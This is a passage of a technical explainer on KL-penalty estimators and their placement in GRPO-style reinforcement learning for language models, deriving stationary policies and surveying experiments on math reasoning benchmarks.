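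GRPO puts $k_3$ in the loss. This does restrain the policy, but it penalizes the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, which Tang and Munos call the "reverse" KL. The restraint comes entirely from the term $\pi_0/\pi-1$, which is included only to reduce variance. Multiplying that term by any constant $\lambda$ leaves the KL estimate unbiased but multiplies the expected gradient by $\lambda$, so the choice of $\lambda$, which should affect only the estimate's variance, also sets the strength of the penalty.

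Putting $k_3$ in the reward pushes the policy the wrong way in the example. The policy already says "no" too rarely, but "no" gets a penalty of 2.391 and "yes" only 0.143, so training makes "no" even rarer. In other cases it can push the policy the right way. If the reference model said "yes" 10% of the time and the policy 50%, it would pull the policy back toward the reference, but with only about a quarter of the correct strength.

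Adding $k_3$ to both the reward and the loss restores the correct gradient, since $-0.202+0.400=0.198$. Adding $k_2$ to the loss also gives the correct gradient, because the derivative of $k_2$ is $k_1\nabla\log\pi$. *KDRL* (2025), which combines reinforcement learning with training on a teacher model's probabilities, also finds that $k_3$ has an unbiased value but a biased gradient, while $k_2$ has a biased value but an unbiased gradient.

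### Effects on later tokens

Replies have many tokens, and most programs compute the estimate for each token separately. In the loss, a token's estimate then affects only that token's probability. The full gradient has another part, because an early token also changes which prefixes come later and how much KL they add. If $\rho_s$ is the ratio $\pi/\pi_0$ for token $s$, the full gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t\Big(\sum_{s\ge t}\log\rho_s\Big)\nabla\log\pi(x_t\mid x_{<t})\Big].$$

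A token-level loss with a correct estimator keeps only the term $s=t$. With $k_3$, this gives a sum of forward-KL gradients at prefixes sampled from the policy, whereas the forward KL over complete replies would use prefixes sampled from the reference model. Tang and Munos point out that the sum is therefore not the gradient of any standard divergence between complete replies.

In the two-token example at $\beta=1$, the tilted optimum begins with $v$ 18.4% of the time. Training with a penalty that is correct at each token but ignores later tokens would settle at 17.6%, because it would count the higher reward after $v$ but not the difference in later KL between the two first tokens. The gap is small here, but such differences have many more chances to build up in long replies.

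Whether these errors matter in practice depends on how far the policy is from the reference model. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a set of competition-style questions. At $\beta=0.001$, $k_3$ in the loss and the correct token-level gradient reached similar rewards at similar KLs. Close to the reference model, the two directions of KL are nearly equal. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to match a 70-billion-parameter one, so the KL was much larger at the start. $k_3$ in the loss barely reduced the KL, while the correct token-level gradient reduced it steadily. Gradients that included the effect on later tokens reduced it faster still.

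### What happened in training

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested all four placements on larger reinforcement-learning runs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with $\beta$ set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Every gradient step used fresh replies, five per problem, with at most 1,024 tokens each. They used RLOO, an algorithm that compares each reply's reward with the average reward of the other replies to the same problem.

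| Placement | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | stable | stable |
| $k_1$ in the loss | stable at 0.05, unstable at 1 | unstable except at 0.1 |
| $k_3$ in the reward | partial or complete collapse at every $\beta$ | partial or complete collapse at every $\beta$ |
| $k_3$ in the loss | stable | stable |

For Qwen with $k_1$ in the loss, the paper's text and a figure caption are inconsistent about the values between 0.05 and 1. Where these runs were stable, they performed about as well as runs with no penalty, as expected if the average gradient is zero. Shah and colleagues suggest that the added noise caused the instability. They attribute the collapse with $k_3$ in the reward to bias and variance. It seems more specific to say that the penalty can push the policy away from the reference model, though they did not measure the penalty's direction during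 these runs.

Of the two stable placements, $k_1$ in the reward did better than $k_3$ in the loss. For Qwen at $\beta=0.05$, the average relative improvement was 6.21% on two sets of math problems and 19.06% on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, it was 15.94% on math and 3.65% on the sciences. A relative improvement of 6.21% would raise a score of 50% to about 53%.

The correct gradient may not explain all of this gain. The comparison holds $\beta$ fixed, but the same $\beta$ gives penalties of different strength in the two placements, and a smaller $\beta$ gave better results in both. Policies trained with $k_3$ in the loss also stayed closer to the reference model in forward KL, so a tighter constraint could explain some of their disadvantage. Shah and colleagues say their measurements of forward KL and entropy don't explain the difference. A comparison at equal KL would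 help separate the two explanations.

Another experiment on Qwen supports the theory more directly. At $\beta=0.1$, adding $k_3$ to both the reward and the loss beat adding it to the loss alone, and performed about as well as $k_1$ in the reward. Adding $k_3$ only to the reward had caused collapse, so the estimator itself was not the problem. But even with the correct gradient, the penalty didn't improve results when Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to predict the inputs and outputs of code. The run with no KL penalty did best.

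### Replies from an older policy

So far every sample has come from the current policy. To save time, developers often generate a large batch of replies and take several gradient steps on it, so the later steps use replies from an older policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The standard correction is to give each sample the importance weight $w=\pi/\pi_{\text{old}}$.

*On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that GRPO applies this weight to the reward term but not to the KL term. Suppose the batch in the yes-or-no example came from an earlier policy that gave each answer half the time. Averaging $k_3$ without weights gives 1.27, more than three times the true KL of 0.368. The gradient of $k_3$ in the loss becomes 1.82, about nine times the correct value of 0.198. Nearly all of that gradient comes from "no", which is common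 in the batch but rare under the current policy.

Their correction is to put $w\,k_3$ in the loss. The weights are 1.8 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no", and the weighted average is again 0.368. The weight also repairs the gradient, provided the code differentiates through it:

$$\nabla(w\,k_3)=w\,\nabla k_3+w\,k_3\,\nabla\log\pi.$$

The second part is the missing score-function term. It remains even when the samples come from the current policy and $w$ equals 1, because $w$ still has a gradient.

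Their experiments don't isolate the effect of this correction. After 400 steps with an 8,000-token context, one of their methods scored 50.7% on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, compared with 33.5% for GRPO and 44.7% for DAPO, a later variant of GRPO. But their method also clipped the weights differently, selected problems the way DAPO does, and updated the reference model during training.

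The per-token weight corrects each token's KL given its prefix, but the prefix also came from the old policy. Correcting for the prefix as well requires multiplying the weights of all the tokens, and the product varies enormously. If each of 1,000 tokens were just 1% more likely under the new policy, the reply's weight would be about 21,000. Shah and colleagues note that practical systems use per-token weights or no weights, so with samples from the old policy, none of the four placements gives an unbiased gradient for the KL over whole replies.

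Asynchronous training makes the samples older still, because one set of machines keeps generating replies while another updates the policy. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 this way on Countdown, a number puzzle, at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, where a higher level means older replies. They used $\beta=0.005$ and trained for up to 350 steps. Training stayed stable with either $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss, but became unstable with $k_1$ in the loss, $k_3$ in the reward or no penalty. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on MATH at level 10, where $k_1$ in the reward again beat $k_3$ in the loss on every test.

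The KL penalty therefore seems more useful with old samples than with fresh ones, even when its gradient is only approximate. Using $k_1$ in the loss is a special case because its average gradient, which is zero on fresh samples, is nonzero on old samples without importance weights. Minimizing it on those old samples lowers the probability of the old policy's outputs, which increases $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi)$ and moves the policy away from its recent behavior.

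### Corrections in later work

According to the commentary *Read on DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek found that $k_3$ can produce unbounded gradients for tokens that are much less likely under the policy than under the reference model, and used the importance weight $w$ in a large model to make the gradient unbiased. The yes-or-no calculation shows the same problem on a small scale. The gradient of $k_3$ for a token contains the factor $\pi_0/\pi$, which is 1,000 if the policy has made the token 1,000 times rarer. Multiplying by $w$ cancels the small $\pi$ in the denominator. The conclusion of DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), credits the model's performance to efficient attention, more training compute and synthetic agent tasks. It does not single out the KL correction, so the model's success is only weak evidence that the correction helps.

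Other corrections change the estimator. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) compares the three estimates for diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several passes. With $k_1$, the estimated KL became strongly negative and the gradients grew out of control. $k_3$ was also unstable, while $k_2$ stayed smooth. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) instead puts $k_1$ in the reward when training a small model to match a larger one.

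In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) multiply the estimate by $\pi/\pi$ and freeze the denominator during differentiation. This factor equals 1, but its gradient is $\nabla\log\pi$, so it adds the missing score-function term without changing the estimate. They also reduce noise by computing the KL exactly for the $k$ most likely tokens and sampling one token to represent the rest.

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that subtracting the KL from the reward before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation changes the objective. Suppose all eight replies to a problem are right, their log-ratios range from 10 to 12, and $\beta=0.001$. The rewards then differ by at most 0.002, but dividing by their standard deviation produces advantages with magnitudes around 1. Without the KL term, all the advantages would be zero. Shah and colleagues avoided this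 problem in their MATH runs with fresh samples because they used RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Their advice to put $k_1$ in the reward therefore doesn't carry over directly to ordinary GRPO.

Yao and colleagues compute the advantage from the original reward, then subtract $\beta\sum_{s\ge t}\log\rho_s$ from it at each token $t$. This keeps each token's effect on later tokens and needs no additional model runs. In their main experiment with a large model, the method increased the share of math problems solved within 16 attempts. It also kept entropy higher and the policy closer to the reference model than penalties in the loss did.

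Zhang and Ba disagree about the later tokens. They accept that the gradient over whole replies is the correct one for $J$, but report that it doesn't help in reasoning and agent tasks, where replies are long and rewards reliable, so they recommend a token-level penalty in the loss instead. The sum of later log-ratios gets noisier as replies grow, so a less noisy gradient for a slightly different objective could train better. Shah and colleagues limited their MATH replies to 1,024 tokens, which may be short enough for the correct gradient to work better. Neither result settles which gradient is better for long replies, because Zhang and Ba's main gains also depend on a moving reference model.

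## The policy that GRPO settles on

GRPO penalizes the forward KL because of where it puts $k_3$, and it also rescales the rewards. Even if training converges perfectly, each choice moves the final policy away from the tilted optimum.

### One GRPO update

In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, an update has four steps:

1. Sample a group of $G$ replies to one prompt from the current policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$.
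2. Score the replies and turn each reward $r_i$ into an advantage, $A_i=(r_i-m)/s$, where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards.
3. For each token, compute the ratio $w=\pi/\pi_{\text{old}}$, and use the smaller of $wA_i$ and $\text{clip}(w)A_i$, where clipping keeps $w$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$.
4. Subtract $\beta k_3$, average over the tokens of each reply and then over the group, and take a gradient step.

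If all the replies in a group get the same reward, every advantage counts as zero.

Clipping removes the incentive to raise a good token's ratio above $1+\varepsilon$ or lower a bad token's ratio below $1-\varepsilon$. It matters only when developers take several gradient steps on the same batch. The *DeepSeekMath* run used 64 replies per question, $\beta=0.04$ and one step per batch, so the ratio was always 1 when the gradient was computed.

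### Deriving the stationary policy

Vojnovic and Yun look for a stationary policy, which is one that maximizes GRPO's objective when the samples come from that same policy. They ignore clipping and assume that the policy can be any distribution over whole replies, as long as it gives zero probability to replies that have zero probability under the reference model.

Let $A(x)$ be the average advantage of reply $x$ when the rest of its group comes from the same policy. At a stationary policy, the derivative of the reward term with respect to $\pi(x)$ is $A(x)$, and the derivative of the penalty is $\beta(1-\pi_0(x)/\pi(x))$. With a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ to keep the probabilities summing to one, the condition is

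$$A(x)-\beta\left(1-\frac{\pi_0(x)}{\pi(x)}\right)=\lambda.$$

Multiplying by $\pi(x)$ and summing over all replies gives $\lambda=0$, because the advantages in each group add up to zero. Therefore

$$\pi(x)=\frac{\pi_0(x)}{1-A(x)/\beta}.$$

This is the forward-KL optimum found earlier, which Zhang and Ba also derive, but with the advantage in place of the reward. (Vojnovic and Yun call this forward KL "reverse" KL.) The advantage depends on the policy, so $\pi$ appears on both sides of the equation.

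For small advantages, the factor $1/(1-A/\beta)$ is close to the exponential $e^{A/\beta}$, but the gap grows quickly as advantages get larger in either direction. An advantage of $0.9\beta$ multiplies a reply's prior probability by 10, while the exponential would multiply it by 2.5. An advantage of $-5\beta$ divides it by 6, while the exponential would divide it by 148.

### Two possible answers

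Suppose a prompt has one right answer with reward 1 and one wrong answer with reward 0, and the policy gives the right one with probability $p$. In a group of two, the right answer gets an advantage of 1 if the other reply is wrong and 0 if it is also right, so its average advantage is $1-p$. If the reference model gives the right answer with probability 0.2, the stationary condition at $\beta=1$ becomes

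$$p=\frac{0.2}{1-(1-p)}=\frac{0.2}{p},$$

so $p=\sqrt{0.2}\approx0.447$.

In a very large group, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and the right answer's advantage is $(1-p)/\sqrt{p(1-p)}=\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. The solution at $\beta=1$ is then 0.670. The table compares these results with the tilted optimum. It also includes groups of eight, for which the condition can be solved numerically.

| Prior for the right answer | $\beta$ | Tilted optimum | GRPO, groups of 2 | GRPO, groups of 8 | GRPO, very large groups |
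|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.405 | 0.447 | 0.640 | 0.670 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | $1-6\times10^{-11}$ | 0.968 | 0.988 | 0.999 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 1 | 0.000003 | 0.001 | 0.462 | 0.500 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.04 | 0.99999 | 0.960 | 0.985 | 0.998 |
| $10^{-12}$ | 0.04 | 0.067 | 0.960 | 0.985 | 0.998 |

When the right answer has a prior of 0.2 and $\beta=0.04$, the tilted optimum almost never gives the wrong answer, while GRPO with groups of two still gives it 3% of the time. With a very small prior, GRPO can do better than tilting. Tilting multiplies the odds of the right answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, so the right answer stays unlikely if its prior is small enough. The factor for GRPO has no upper limit. Vojnovic and Yun show that, for any nonzero prior, GRPO's success rate is at least $1-\beta$ for groups of two and at least $1/(1+\beta^2)$ for very large groups.

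Training could hardly reach these endpoints from a prior of $10^{-6}$. With 64 replies per group, only about one group in 16,000 would contain a right answer, and in the rest, only the KL penalty would affect the update. The large-group formula needs even more samples to be accurate. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate how many replies per group bring the average reward gradient within 5% of its large-group value. The number is 11 at a success rate of 50% and 69 at 5%. At $10^{-6}$, their approximate formula gives 2.5 million, which is an underestimate for successes this rare.

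When good replies are common enough to sample, fixed-point calculations can be accurate. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) calculated the probability that a model trained with GRPO should end up giving the best answer when the reward includes a diversity bonus. It predicted 0.686 and 0.713 for two group sizes, and a trained 9-billion-parameter model reached 0.695 and 0.717. The close match supports the general method but doesn't test the formula with the KL penalty.

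### Dividing by the standard deviation

In a large group, the advantage divided by $\beta$ is

$$\frac{A(x)}{\beta}=\frac{r(x)-\bar r}{\beta\sigma},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward under the current policy. Dividing the reward by $\sigma$ therefore has the same effect on the stationary policy as replacing $\beta$ with $\beta\sigma$.

With right-or-wrong rewards, $\sigma=\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the effective penalty depends on how hard the prompt is for the current policy. At $\beta=0.04$, the effective coefficient is 0.02 when the policy succeeds half the time and 0.004 when it succeeds 1% or 99% of the time. The penalty weakens during training as the policy's success rate approaches 100%.

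The two-answer example separates the effect of normalizing by the standard deviation from the effect of the KL's direction. With right-or-wrong rewards and groups of two, a group with one right and one wrong reply always has a standard deviation of 0.5, so dividing by it doubles the centered rewards. This offsets the shrinkage from including each reply in its own group's mean, so the average advantage is $r(x)-\bar r$. The change from 0.405 to 0.447 therefore comes entirely from the forward KL, and the rise from 0.447 to 0.670 comes from normalizing by the standard deviation.

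Normalization also removes the scale of the reward, which matters for the tilted optimum. Multiplying all rewards by ten doesn't change GRPO's advantages at all. In a group of two, only the sign of the reward difference matters, so a reward model's preference by 0.001 counts as much as a preference by 1. In the original four-reply example at $\beta=1$, GRPO with groups of two settles on the following policy:

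| Policy | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted optimum | 0.346 | 0.470 | 0.141 | 0.043 |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 0.368 | 0.410 | 0.123 | 0.100 |

GRPO makes the overrated reply D more than twice as likely as tilting does. Correcting D's reward from 2 to 1.01 would not help, because D would still have the higher reward in every comparison.

If the scores are noisy, the policy GRPO settles on depends on how often one answer beats the other. Suppose the preferred answer wins 70% of comparisons and loses 30%. With a prior of 0.2, $\beta=0.04$ and groups of two, the formula of Vojnovic and Yun gives it a probability of 92%. GRPO can therefore exaggerate a majority preference, as the tilted optimum does at small $\beta$.

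There are also arguments for dividing by the standard deviation. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) interprets the division as an adaptive step size that is larger when rewards vary little. Bay and Yearick compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division, by simulating 6,000 prompts, each with its own one-parameter policy. After 150 steps with groups of eight, the average success rate on the quarter of prompts that started out hardest was 99% with GRPO and 88% with Dr. GRPO.

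The simulation had no KL penalty, so it measured training speed rather than a change in the final policy. If developers add a penalty but divide only the reward term by $\sigma$, the division changes the balance between reward and penalty as well as the step size.

### Restoring the tilted optimum

Vojnovic and Yun identify two changes that together bring back the tilted optimum:

1. Use the importance-weighted $k_3$ described earlier, which restores the reverse KL.
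2. Subtract the mean reward but don't divide by the standard deviation.

The table shows the success rates with very large groups, a prior of 0.2 and $\beta=1$.

| Reward term | GRPO's forward KL | Corrected reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Divided by the standard deviation | 0.670 | 0.681 |
| Only the mean subtracted | 0.447 | 0.405 |

Correcting the penalty alone barely changes the result here, because most of the difference comes from the normalization.

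In finite groups, a discrepancy remains even after both changes. Each reply counts toward its own group's mean, which shrinks the average advantage by a factor of $(G-1)/G$. Bay and Yearick say that the learning rate can absorb this constant, but that is true only without a KL penalty. With a penalty, the factor shrinks only the reward term, which raises the effective $\beta$ by a factor of $G/(G-1)$. The increase is 1.6% for groups of 64 and 14% for groups of eight. For groups of two, the effective $\beta$ doubles, and the example settles at 0.292 instead of 0.405. Comparing each reply with the average of the *other* replies, as RLOO does, removes the discrepancy.

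### Success amplification

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studies GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards and an exact reverse KL penalty. He also ignores clipping and allows any distribution, but follows the policy from round to round. In each round, the advantages come from the previous policy, and the new policy is the exact tilted optimum for those advantages. The difference between the right and wrong advantages is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the success rate follows

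$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n}=\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})}}\right),$$

where $p_0$ is the reference model's success rate. (Mroueh adds a small constant under the square root to avoid dividing by zero.)

The exponential is always greater than 1, so if $p_0$ is between 0 and 1, every round ends with a higher success rate than the reference model's. Any value the sequence settles on is also higher than $p_0$. Mroueh calls this success amplification.

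The success rate doesn't have to rise in every round. With $p_0=0.2$ and $\beta=1$, it rises from 20% to 75%, then falls to 72% and 70% before settling at 68%. It may also never settle. With $p_0=0.001$ and $\beta=5$, it jumps to 35%, drops to 0.15%, rises to 14% and keeps oscillating, because a low success rate gives right answers a very large advantage and the next round overshoots.

Mroueh tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with $\beta=0.1$ and groups of 16. The average success rate on 1,319 test questions rose from 21% to 37.5% after one pass through the training data. The rate quickly reached 100% on some questions, oscillated on others, and hardly changed on those the original model never solved.

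Mroueh found that success rates moved closer to the predicted values during training but stopped short of them. At $\beta=0.1$, the recursion predicts a success rate of almost 100% even if the reference model succeeds only once in a million tries. The theory assumes that training can optimize the policy separately and completely for each prompt, whereas the experiment tested one small network on questions outside its training set. Mroueh attributes the gap to statistical and computational errors.

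### The implied objective

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, ask what GRPO maximizes with right-or-wrong rewards and no KL penalty. In the large-group limit, its average gradient for one prompt is

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla\left(2\arcsin\sqrt p\right).$$

GRPO therefore maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ over prompts, while plain policy-gradient training maximizes the average of $p$. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) reaches the same arcsine objective. Davis and Recht also derive the exact function for finite groups, which is more complicated, and show that fine-tuning on correct replies sampled from the current policy approximately maximizes the average of $\log p$.

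All these functions increase with $p$, so a sufficiently flexible policy maximizes each of them by always answering correctly. Davis and Recht conclude that the choice of function affects the course of training but not the optimum, and they see no reason to prefer any of them to $p$ itself. With a KL penalty, the optimum does depend on the function, because it balances gains in the function against increases in the penalty.

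Adding the penalty connects the three analyses. The large-group policy that Vojnovic and Yun derive maximizes

$$2\arcsin\sqrt p-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi),$$

while Mroueh's fixed points below 100% are the points where the slope of the same expression with $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$ is zero. Vojnovic and Yun find the same points when they correct the penalty but keep the normalization.

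With the corrected penalty, training can have more than one endpoint. For a prior of 0.2 and $\beta=1$, the objective's slope is zero at success rates of 68% and about 93%. Vojnovic and Yun describe both as maximizing the objective, but the higher one is unstable. A policy just below it moves back toward 68%, and one just above it moves toward 100%. Training that starts from the reference model settles at 68%, even though always answering correctly has a higher score (1.53 compared with 1.40).

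Normalization thus weakens the earlier argument that a KL penalty keeps the probability of every reply above zero. As the probability of a wrong answer, $1-p$, approaches zero, the slope of the arcsine grows like $1/\sqrt{1-p}$. The slope of the reverse KL grows only logarithmically, so it can't stop the policy from eliminating wrong answers. The slope of GRPO's forward KL grows like $1/(1-p)$, which is fast enough to prevent this. In groups of finite size $G$, the slope of the reward term can't exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, so either penalty keeps the probability of a wrong answer above zero, though it may be tiny.

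## Training without a fixed reference or a finished optimization

The calculations of where GRPO converges assume a fixed reference model, a positive $\beta$ and training that continues until the policy stops changing. Many training runs for reasoning models don't meet all three conditions, because developers set $\beta$ to zero, keep replacing the reference model or stop after a chosen number of steps. The starting model still shapes the result, and in a simplified case we can calculate by how much.

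### Who drops the penalty, and why

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, omits the KL term on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning can move far from its starting point, so the restriction isn't needed. *Magistral* (2025), which describes Mistral's first reasoning models, says that GRPO policies diverge substantially even with the penalty, and that the benefit doesn't justify the compute used to keep a reference model. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Dr. GRPO, argues instead that the penalty keeps the policy near text on which a learned reward model is accurate, and that this is unnecessary with a rule-based checker.

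The argument from reliable checkers seems stronger than the argument from drift, because a large drift doesn't show that the task requires one. If the reference model answers correctly with probability $p$, conditioning it on a right answer requires a KL of $\log(1/p)$. For a problem it solves once in a thousand attempts, that is 6.9 nats for the whole reply, or about 0.0007 nats per token over 10,000 tokens. A policy that moves much further is also changing things the checker doesn't test. In Mistral's early experiments, the model mixed English, Chinese and Russian words in its reasoning. The developers fixed this with an extra reward of 0.1 for using a single language, which staying close to a reference model would normally encourage.

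Some ablations favor removing the penalty. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) tested it on a 7-billion-parameter model, and the runs without it had the best average scores and the most growth in reply length. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) found that replies also grew longer without the penalty in machine translation, but most of the improvement in quality came before the replies lengthened. *DAPO* also removed the penalty, but the effect of doing so is unknown because it isn't one of the five changes to GRPO whose gains the paper reports. Those five changes raised a 32-billion-parameter model's reported score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 30 to 50.

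The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which the developers first trained a 7-billion-parameter model with $\beta=0.001$, then continued from that checkpoint with either the same $\beta$ or zero. With the penalty, the KL fell rapidly toward zero. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that model, adds that the AIME score leveled off. The exact optimum can't explain this, because at $\beta=0.001$ the reward for one right answer offsets the penalty on 1,000 nats of KL. The penalty more likely interfered with the training process. When every reply in a group earns the same reward, the reward contributes no gradient in GRPO, but the penalty still applies to every token.

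Other experiments did worse with a weaker KL penalty or none. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without a penalty and that a $\beta$ of 0.0001 prevented this. In *Where to Look* (2026), which tests whether models can move to a target viewpoint, the fine-tuned starting model succeeded 24.8% of the time. GRPO lowered this to 15.0% at $\beta=0.05$ and to 9.4% at $\beta=0.01$. With exact optimization, a smaller $\beta$ can't lower the average reward, so either the optimization failed or the training reward was a poor match for the test. A mismatch is plausible because the training covered single turns, while the task takes several moves.

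Projects still differ on whether to keep the KL penalty. The survey lists SRPO and MiMo among those that dropped it, and Light-R1 and Logic-RL among those that kept it and still improved substantially. *UloRL* (2025), which trains models to write very long replies, follows *DAPO* in removing the penalty, while *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a study of many base models, keeps it. *DeepTool* (2026) includes a KL term in its loss but lists its coefficient as 0.0, so the formula alone can mislead. *DeepSeek-V3.2* varies the penalty's strength by domain and reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. This is consistent with the Bayesian account, because each prompt has its own optimum and can have its own $\beta$.

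### Early stopping as an implicit prior

Without a penalty toward the reference model, training can still limit how far each step moves. Suppose that each update starts from the current policy $\pi_t$ and maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)]-\frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. This is the usual objective with $\pi_t$ as the reference and $1/\eta$ as the coefficient, so its solution is $\pi_{t+1}(x)\propto\pi_t(x)\,e^{\eta r(x)}$. After $T$ steps from the reference model,

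$$\pi_T(x)\propto\pi_0(x)\,e^{T\eta\,r(x)}.$$

This is the tilted optimum for $\beta=1/(T\eta)$, so training follows the same path as the natural policy gradient. Stopping early therefore acts like a KL penalty, and doubling the number of steps halves the effective $\beta$. With $\eta=0.1$ in the four-reply example, training gives the policy for $\beta=1$ after 10 steps and for $\beta=0.1$ after 100. Average quality peaks after about 20 steps and is almost zero after 100.

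We can estimate the effective $\beta$ from a run's results, although we can't read $\eta$ from the training program's learning rate, which applies to the network's weights. With right-or-wrong rewards, $1/\beta$ equals the increase in the log-odds of a right answer. If training raises one prompt's success rate from 20% to 90% and another's from 50% to 90%, the effective $\beta$ is 0.28 for the first and 0.46 for the second. The formula uses one $\beta$ for every prompt, so comparing these estimates tests how closely a run follows it.

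Some runs limit each step and also penalize distance from the original model. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, give a total strength $b$ to the two penalties, with a share $\alpha$ for the original model and $1-\alpha$ for the current policy. The optimum of each update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(x)\propto\pi_0(x)^{\alpha}\,\pi_t(x)^{1-\alpha}\,e^{r(x)/b}.$$

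Repeating this with a fixed reward gives $\pi_t(x)\propto\pi_0(x)\,e^{c_t r(x)}$, where

$$c_t=\frac{1-(1-\alpha)^t}{\alpha b}.$$

With $b=1$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the effective $\beta = 1/c_t$ is 1 after one step and 0.15 after ten, and approaches 0.1. In the first few steps, $c_t$ grows almost in proportion to $t$, so the result depends mostly on when training stops. Later, the penalty toward the original model determines the limit, and the penalty toward the current policy no longer affects the result.

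He and colleagues tested two versions of this double penalty on 1,000 helpfulness prompts. A language model acting as judge preferred their replies to those of ordinary PPO 58.5% and 60.4% of the time, and both versions earned more reward for a given KL from the original model. He and colleagues attribute this to reaching good replies that the original model makes unlikely, but it may have another explanation. The double penalty and ordinary PPO both target tilted optima, and no policy can earn more reward than a tilted optimum at the same KL. The improvement therefore shows that ordinary PPO was falling short of its own optimum.

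### Why the equivalence is only approximate

The early-stopping formula assumes that each update multiplies a reply's probability by $e^{\eta r}$, up to normalization. Ordinary gradient training doesn't do this, because it favors replies that are already common, and the practical details of large runs add further differences.

Clipping slows the rise in probability of rare tokens. *DAPO* points out that with the usual limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012 in one round of updates, while the limit never restrains a token at 0.9. An exact tilt that multiplied the odds of both tokens by 1.5 would move them to 0.015 and 0.931. At 20% per round, a token needs at least 22 rounds to go from 0.01 to 0.5. *DAPO* raises the upper limit to 28%, which reduces this minimum to 16 rounds. Mistral's developers adjusted their upper limit between 26% and 28% to keep entropy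 steady.

Liu and colleagues show that GRPO's averaging also depends on length. Dividing each answer's loss by its number of tokens makes the update per token ten times as large for a correct answer of 200 tokens as for one of 2,000. The short answer becomes more likely relative to the long one even though both get the same reward, whereas tilting would preserve the ratio of their probabilities. Long wrong answers are penalized less per token than short ones, which can make wrong answers grow longer during training. *DAPO* and *Magistral* instead divide by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token has the same weight.

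GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards, so the step size varies between prompts and the same number of steps corresponds to a different $\beta$ for each one.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* adds a rule that drops a below-average reply from the update if the current policy already makes it much less likely than the sampling policy did. The rule improved stability in some settings, but training toward the exact tilt would have kept making such replies less likely.

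Sampling noise also accumulates in the exponent. Suppose each step estimates every reply's reward with an independent error of standard deviation 1. After 1,000 steps with $\eta=0.01$, the log-ratio of two equally good replies has a typical error of $0.01\sqrt{2\times1{,}000}\approx0.45$, so their relative probability is off by a factor of about 1.6. The distortion can be much larger in practice because real errors are not independent, and early errors reinforce themselves.

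### Resetting the reference model

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) keeps the KL penalty but periodically replaces the reference with the latest policy. This is meant to balance exploration and stability in runs of thousands of steps, during which the policy could move far from its first reference. ProRL, another method for long runs, also keeps the penalty but resets the reference to a recent copy of the policy, along with the optimizer's internal state. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), ProRL's developers did this because they found that standard training stalls after a few hundred steps, when the accumulated KL from a fixed reference comes to dominate the objective.

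If training reaches the optimum before each reset, the process is the repeated Bayesian updating described earlier. After $k$ complete optimizations,

$$\pi_k(x)\propto\pi_0(x)\,e^{k\,r(x)/\beta}.$$

After $k$ optimizations, with the reference reset between one and the next ($k-1$ resets), the effective $\beta$ is $\beta/k$. Four optimizations at $\beta=1$ turn the four-reply reference model into the policy for $\beta=0.25$, which gives D 58% of the time. If the optimizations are incomplete but each still produces a tilt, their exponents add in the same way, and the effective $\beta$ falls more slowly.

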